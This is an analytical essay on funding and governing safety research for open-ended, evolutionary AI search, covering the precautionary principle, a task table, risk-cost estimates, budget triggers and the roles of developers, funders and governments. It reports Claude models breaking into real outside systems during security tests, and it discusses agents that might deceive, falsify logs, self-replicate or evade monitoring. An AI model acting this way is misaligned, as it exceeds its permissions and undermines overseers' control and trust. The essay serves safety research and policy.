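When proposing AI-generating algorithms in 2019, Clune raised the more basic question of whether anyone should try to build them. Clune thought this route more dangerous than assembling AI by hand, partly because it aims to start a runaway process. Somebody might combine the right components with enough computing power and realise only afterwards what they had done. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected warning signs first, but couldn't rule out a sudden jump.

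Clune also worried that agents that evolve by fighting for survival might be violent or deceitful, and that some people would use such competition if they believed it was the fastest route to advanced AI, even if they were wrong. The agents might also suffer. Evolution on Earth caused immense suffering on the way to human intelligence, and Clune asked whether researchers should ban algorithms that might repeat it.

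Clune still favoured going ahead, for three reasons. New technology has mostly done more good than harm, though this one could be an exception. Society can prepare better for an approach it knows about. And if this is the fastest way to general AI, somebody will pursue it anyway.

The last reason supports preparing for AI-generating algorithms but not speeding them up. Clune also asked for much more investment in them, which would presumably bring the dangerous moment closer. Clune argued that even a 1% to 5% chance of reaching general AI first would justify a corresponding share of research funding. If that rule is sound, it applies at least as well to research on making these systems safe. Clune would probably agree, having called safety research specific to this route essential and urged the people building the algorithms to do some of it.

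### What the precautionary argument requires

Müller and colleagues base their case for regulation on the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this principle, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

This modest rule removes one excuse for waiting, but it doesn't specify which measures a government should take. It also covers only cost-effective measures, so somebody still has to estimate what each one costs and how much harm it prevents.

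Müller and colleagues then go much further. They argue that because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Under this rule, neither cost nor probability matters. A one-in-ten chance of collapse would call for the same response as a one-in-a-million chance, as long as some expert took each of them seriously.

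Worst-case planning would justify almost any measure, including ending all evolutionary search. By the same reasoning, it would justify ending all training of advanced AI, since some experts expect ordinary training to end in catastrophe too. It can also support the opposite policy, because a ban on evolutionary search might leave the field to secretive developers or stop testers from using such searches to find failures in other models. If the worst case is bad with or without a ban, worst-case planning gives no basis for choosing between them.

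In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry also objects that applying the precautionary principle means counting the risks of a new technology and ignoring the benefits people lose without it. Boudry blames precaution for tens of thousands of early deaths from the air pollution of fossil fuels that nuclear power could have replaced. Another example is the suspension of AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over blood clots, when the disease itself caused far more of them. But the feared harm in these cases was limited, and Boudry doesn't claim that the dangers of AI are as exaggerated. Boudry also acknowledges that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a long-standing critic of the precautionary principle, accepts an "anti-catastrophe principle" for risks that are truly terrible and irreversible.

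The two sides also disagree about whose judgement counts. Müller and colleagues find it alarming that they and Hendrycks, an AI safety expert, share the intuition that regulation is needed immediately. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had read Hendrycks and cite his paper to support their own argument. Boudry replies that predictions about superintelligence also need input from people who study what it means for a system to have goals, such as biologists and psychologists. That is a fair complaint about much of the debate, but two of the three people Boudry is answering are evolutionary biologists.

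The strongest argument for precaution is that some mistakes can't be undone. A developer who pauses a search for a year loses that year but can then resume, whereas nobody can recall published weights or an agent that copies itself across the internet. This argument strongly supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Both sides want that ban, and developers would presumably lose little by it, since few useful products need to copy themselves without permission. The same argument is a much weaker reason to stop a search in a sandbox, where the developer can delete every copy.

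### Sorting the tasks

Shah's claim can be tested by going through the safety tasks and asking which of them a developer would need anyway.

| Task | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the evaluator and its logs | Useful for all AI | Models also learn to cheat in ordinary training |
| Sandboxes, limited permissions and shutdown tests | Useful for all AI | Any agent with tools can do damage |
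| Testing for rare failures | Useful for all AI | Users suffer from them however the developer built the product |
| Checking that behaviour carries over from simulation to the real world | Useful for all AI | Any agent trained in simulation can meet surprises outside |
| Safety tests between versions | More urgent | New versions arrive every few hours, not every few months |
| Records of descent | More urgent | Ordinary models have ancestors too, but far fewer |
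| Automatic interpretability | More urgent | A search could invent designs faster than people can study them |
| Studying how environments shape agents | More urgent | The environment is one of the few things the designer controls |
| Asking whether agents can suffer | More urgent | A search may create and discard huge numbers of them |
| Safety gate and quarantine for the archive | Only for open-ended search | Ordinary training has no archive from which to pick parents |
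| Measuring whether selection favours risky variants | Only for open-ended search | It requires a pool of competing variants |
| Forking a search to see how far the results diverge | Only for open-ended search | It measures how predictable the search is |
| Reaching wanted results without ever finding unwanted ones | Only for open-ended search | Directed search doesn't set out to find as many new things as possible |
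| Learning which incentives steer a search | Only for open-ended search | In directed search, the developer can usually reward the goal itself |

Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term dangers to come from agents that behave well in simulation and fail outside it. Testing this with real robots is slow, so they suggest using two simulators, a crude one for training and a more accurate one to stand in for reality. The experiment would take little effort, but passing it wouldn't guarantee that an agent succeeds in the real world. They raise the problem for open-ended search, but a robot trained towards one fixed goal has it too, so it belongs with the tasks useful for all AI.

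One proposal for learning which incentives steer a search is to train a controller that chooses the search's rewards. Researchers give the controller an exact description of the result they want, and it improves by seeing what the search then produces. This wouldn't help a developer who can't describe the goal exactly, and describing it is usually the hard part. But if the controller failed even with an exact description, that would be strong evidence that people can't yet steer that kind of search.

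Some of these classifications are debatable. Forking a search resembles training an ordinary model several times with different random seeds, and avoiding unwanted results resembles safe exploration in reinforcement learning. A company that chooses between several versions of a chatbot could also measure whether it tends to pick risky ones. Most of the tasks classed as unique to open-ended search therefore closely resemble tasks for other kinds of AI, so Shah seems largely right about the kinds of problem.

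That doesn't settle how much effort to spend, because a difference in difficulty can mean a very large difference in effort. For example, thoroughly testing the 80 variants in a Darwin Gödel Machine run for rare failures takes 80 times as many tests as testing one finished model. Shah also says a main difference between the two approaches is that it is much less clear how far people could control the result of open-ended search, even if they knew what they wanted. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives but doesn't choose the products.

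### An illustrative estimate

How much to spend depends on how much risk the spending would remove. A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{risk removed} = p \times r \times e.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that open-ended search becomes a main route to powerful AI, $r$ is the extra chance of a catastrophe if it does, and $e$ is the share of that extra risk that a safety programme would remove. Suppose that $p$ is 30%, $r$ is 1 percentage point and $e$ is a tenth. The programme then removes

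$$0.3 \times 1 \times 0.1 = 0.03$$

percentage points of risk, or 3 chances in 10,000.

All three numbers are invented. To turn the result into money, suppose also that the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion.

| Extra risk if open-ended search becomes a main route | Risk removed | Most the programme is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.003 points | $30 million |
| 1 point | 0.03 points | $300 million |
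| 5 points | 0.15 points | $1.5 billion |

The extra risk, $r$, is the largest source of uncertainty in the result. Doubling any of the three numbers would double the result, but $r$ is the least certain. Reasonable people might put $p$ anywhere from 10% to 60%, which changes the result sixfold, and $e$ anywhere from 5% to 20%, which changes it fourfold. The range for $r$ changes it fiftyfold. Even that range may be too narrow, since lab evolution that selects for safety might reduce risk, in which case there would be no extra risk for a programme to remove.

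A worthwhile programme may still not be the best use of the money. Suppose that AI poses a 3-point risk of catastrophe whichever way people build it, and that a general safety programme of the same cost would remove 2% of all AI risk, including any added by open-ended search. With $r$ at 1 point, the general programme removes

$$0.02 \times (3 + 0.3 \times 1) = 0.066$$

points, more than twice as much as the specialised one. The specialised programme does better only if $r$ is above 2.5 points.

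It is therefore valuable to measure the extra risk before choosing. Suppose that 0.1, 1 and 5 points are equally likely. A funder who must choose without knowing the true figure should pick the general programme, which removes 0.072 points on average. A funder who could learn the figure first would switch to the specialised programme if it was 5, and would remove 0.092 points on average. Knowing the figure is worth the difference of 0.02 points, or $20 billion × 0.01 = $200 million at the same invented price. No experiment would give a perfect answer, but the useful ones cost far less than $200 million.

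By the same arithmetic, if a year without open-ended search cost society $10 billion in lost benefits, the delay would have to remove a full point of risk to break even. The expected extra risk in the central case is only 0.3 points, so even a delay that removed all of it would cost too much. If the year cost $1 billion, the delay would break even by removing a third of the extra risk. The lower figure may be more accurate for now, because ordinary training still produces most of the progress in AI and would continue during the delay.

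### How weak assurance is for ordinary models

Estimating how much risk open-ended search *adds* requires measuring the risk of ordinary models, which even well-informed assessors can barely do at present.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims people did not intend. Three METR staff assessed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, not because the safeguards or the alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

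A safety case that rests on models' limited ability weakens as the models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Some of Anthropic's arguments that its models are aligned would be harder to apply to evolved systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons to think the company has not missed severe, pervasive misalignment in its models: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. If a search changed the model's weights or learning method in unfamiliar ways, experience with earlier models would be a poorer guide, and Anthropic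 would have to examine the search as well as the training. The test results would still be evidence, but only about the variant tested. If the search changed only the scaffold, all four reasons would still apply to the model inside it, but not to what the model could do with the new scaffold.

Developers also overlook incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts the search had missed, and it came to light in August when staff were gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had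 Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

The wider scan is reassuring, but a seven-month delay would be a serious problem in an evolutionary search. In the earlier calculation, an unsafe trait spread to most variants in twelve rounds, which a fast search could complete in days.

One reason to put general safety work first is that a better way to detect misalignment would help with ordinary models now and evolved ones later. Without it, nobody can say with much confidence whether evolution has made a model more misaligned.

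### What to buy first

With a small budget, say one researcher and a few thousand dollars of computing, a laboratory that evolves scaffolds in a sandbox should buy things in this order:

1. Move the scores, logs and permission settings out of the agents' reach.
2. Give every variant a short safety test before it can become a parent.
3. Save the rejected variants where the agents can't read them, and scan every log.
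4. Run the search repeatedly with and without the safety test, and compare the results.

Protecting the logs comes first because a falsified log would undermine every later step. Scanning all the logs is realistic because a run of 80 variants with at most 200 benchmark tasks each produces no more than 16,000 task logs, about a ninth of the number in Anthropic's first search. The repeated runs are also cheap. Ten with the test and ten without would cost about $900 at the price of the 2026 rerun, plus the cost of the safety tests.

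A medium budget could pay a team of five to ten people for a few years. The team should do everything on the small list, then have people who don't work on the search run a separate reference test. Its main project should be the randomised trial that compares evolved products with ordinary ones, because the size of the extra risk would most change later decisions. After that, it should run forked searches and try to make the whole search go wrong. Shah is particularly keen on research into how environments shape agents, such as finding out what about an environment makes an agent trained in it cautious about risk. The team should include this research because it would also help with ordinary reinforcement learning.

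A leading developer or national programme with a large budget shouldn't commit it all at once. Until the trial's results are in, most of the money should go to general problems such as detecting misalignment and monitoring agents. If the extra risk turns out to be small, the money can stay there. If it is large, the next priorities are automatic interpretability for unfamiliar architectures and methods for avoiding dangerous results altogether. Both are hard enough to use up a lot of money without producing anything useful, so they come last at smaller budgets. Some work on them should still start early, because even a rushed programme could come too late if it began after the trial.

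### Events that should raise the budget

| Event | What to pay for |
|---|---|
| A search starts to change model weights, architectures or its own evaluator | A new safety plan, and fresh tests of the whole process |
| A leading developer's best model loses much of its gain when the archive or selection is removed | The medium programme, if it hasn't started |
| Safety falls in repeated searches, or differs widely between forked branches | More specialised research, and a pause in releases from that search |
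| A developer plans to publish the weights of an evolved model | An outside audit before publication |
| Reviewers get worse at predicting which tests new variants will fail | More reviewers, or a slower search |
| An outsider finds an incident that the developer's monitoring missed | A new scan of old logs, and independent monitoring |
| A self-copying agent survives and changes outside a test | An emergency response across companies and countries |

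Evidence that open-ended search is dangerous should raise the budget more than evidence that it is spreading. If $p$ rises from 30% to 60%, the value of the specialised programme doubles. If $r$ rises from 1 point to 5, its value increases fivefold and it becomes more valuable than the general programme.

Funders should write down the triggers in advance and name somebody to decide whether one has occurred, because a developer that both sets a threshold and judges whether it has been crossed will find it easy to put off an expensive response. METR, for example, doubted whether Anthropic's models were still below the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's August report also updated that threshold, though there can be good reasons to do so. Specialised funding should shrink if several large trials find no extra risk.

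### What falls to developers, funders and governments

Developers should pay for the safeguards on their own searches, since they control the copies and profit from the products. Sheth and colleagues want companies to test their oversight mechanisms rigorously and to assess catastrophic risks together with outside organisations, universities and governments. A company can test its oversight mechanisms alone, but the joint assessments require giving outsiders real access. Preparing for those outsiders can also turn up things the company has missed, as it did with the fourth Claude incident.

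Funders should pay for work that individual developers have little reason to fund, such as the randomised trial, shared benchmarks and replications of worrying results. Sheth and colleagues want funders to press researchers in the field to address the safety of their own work. A funder could ask for a safety plan with every grant application and pay for the extra runs it requires. Ecoffet and colleagues recommend studying control in low-stakes systems before the problem becomes critical, and small grants are well suited to such studies.

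Governments have to handle the risks that one careful developer can't remove. The best-supported measure is a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, which seems reasonable for products with access to real accounts but excessive for a student's sandbox experiment. Sheth and colleagues want public consultation before deployment and mandatory audits of "sufficiently capable" open-ended systems, but they don't define that term, so a regulator would have to define it.

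The regulator would also have to decide what auditors may publish. Anthropic said it redacted METR's study of research acceleration to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose that evidence was missing and to say whether its findings depended on that evidence. METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February report (METR, 2026) led it to expect changes in the public version, so outside criticism can have an effect even under a voluntary arrangement. A law could keep the protection for trade secrets, give a public body access to the full evidence, and remove the developer's power to veto a review.
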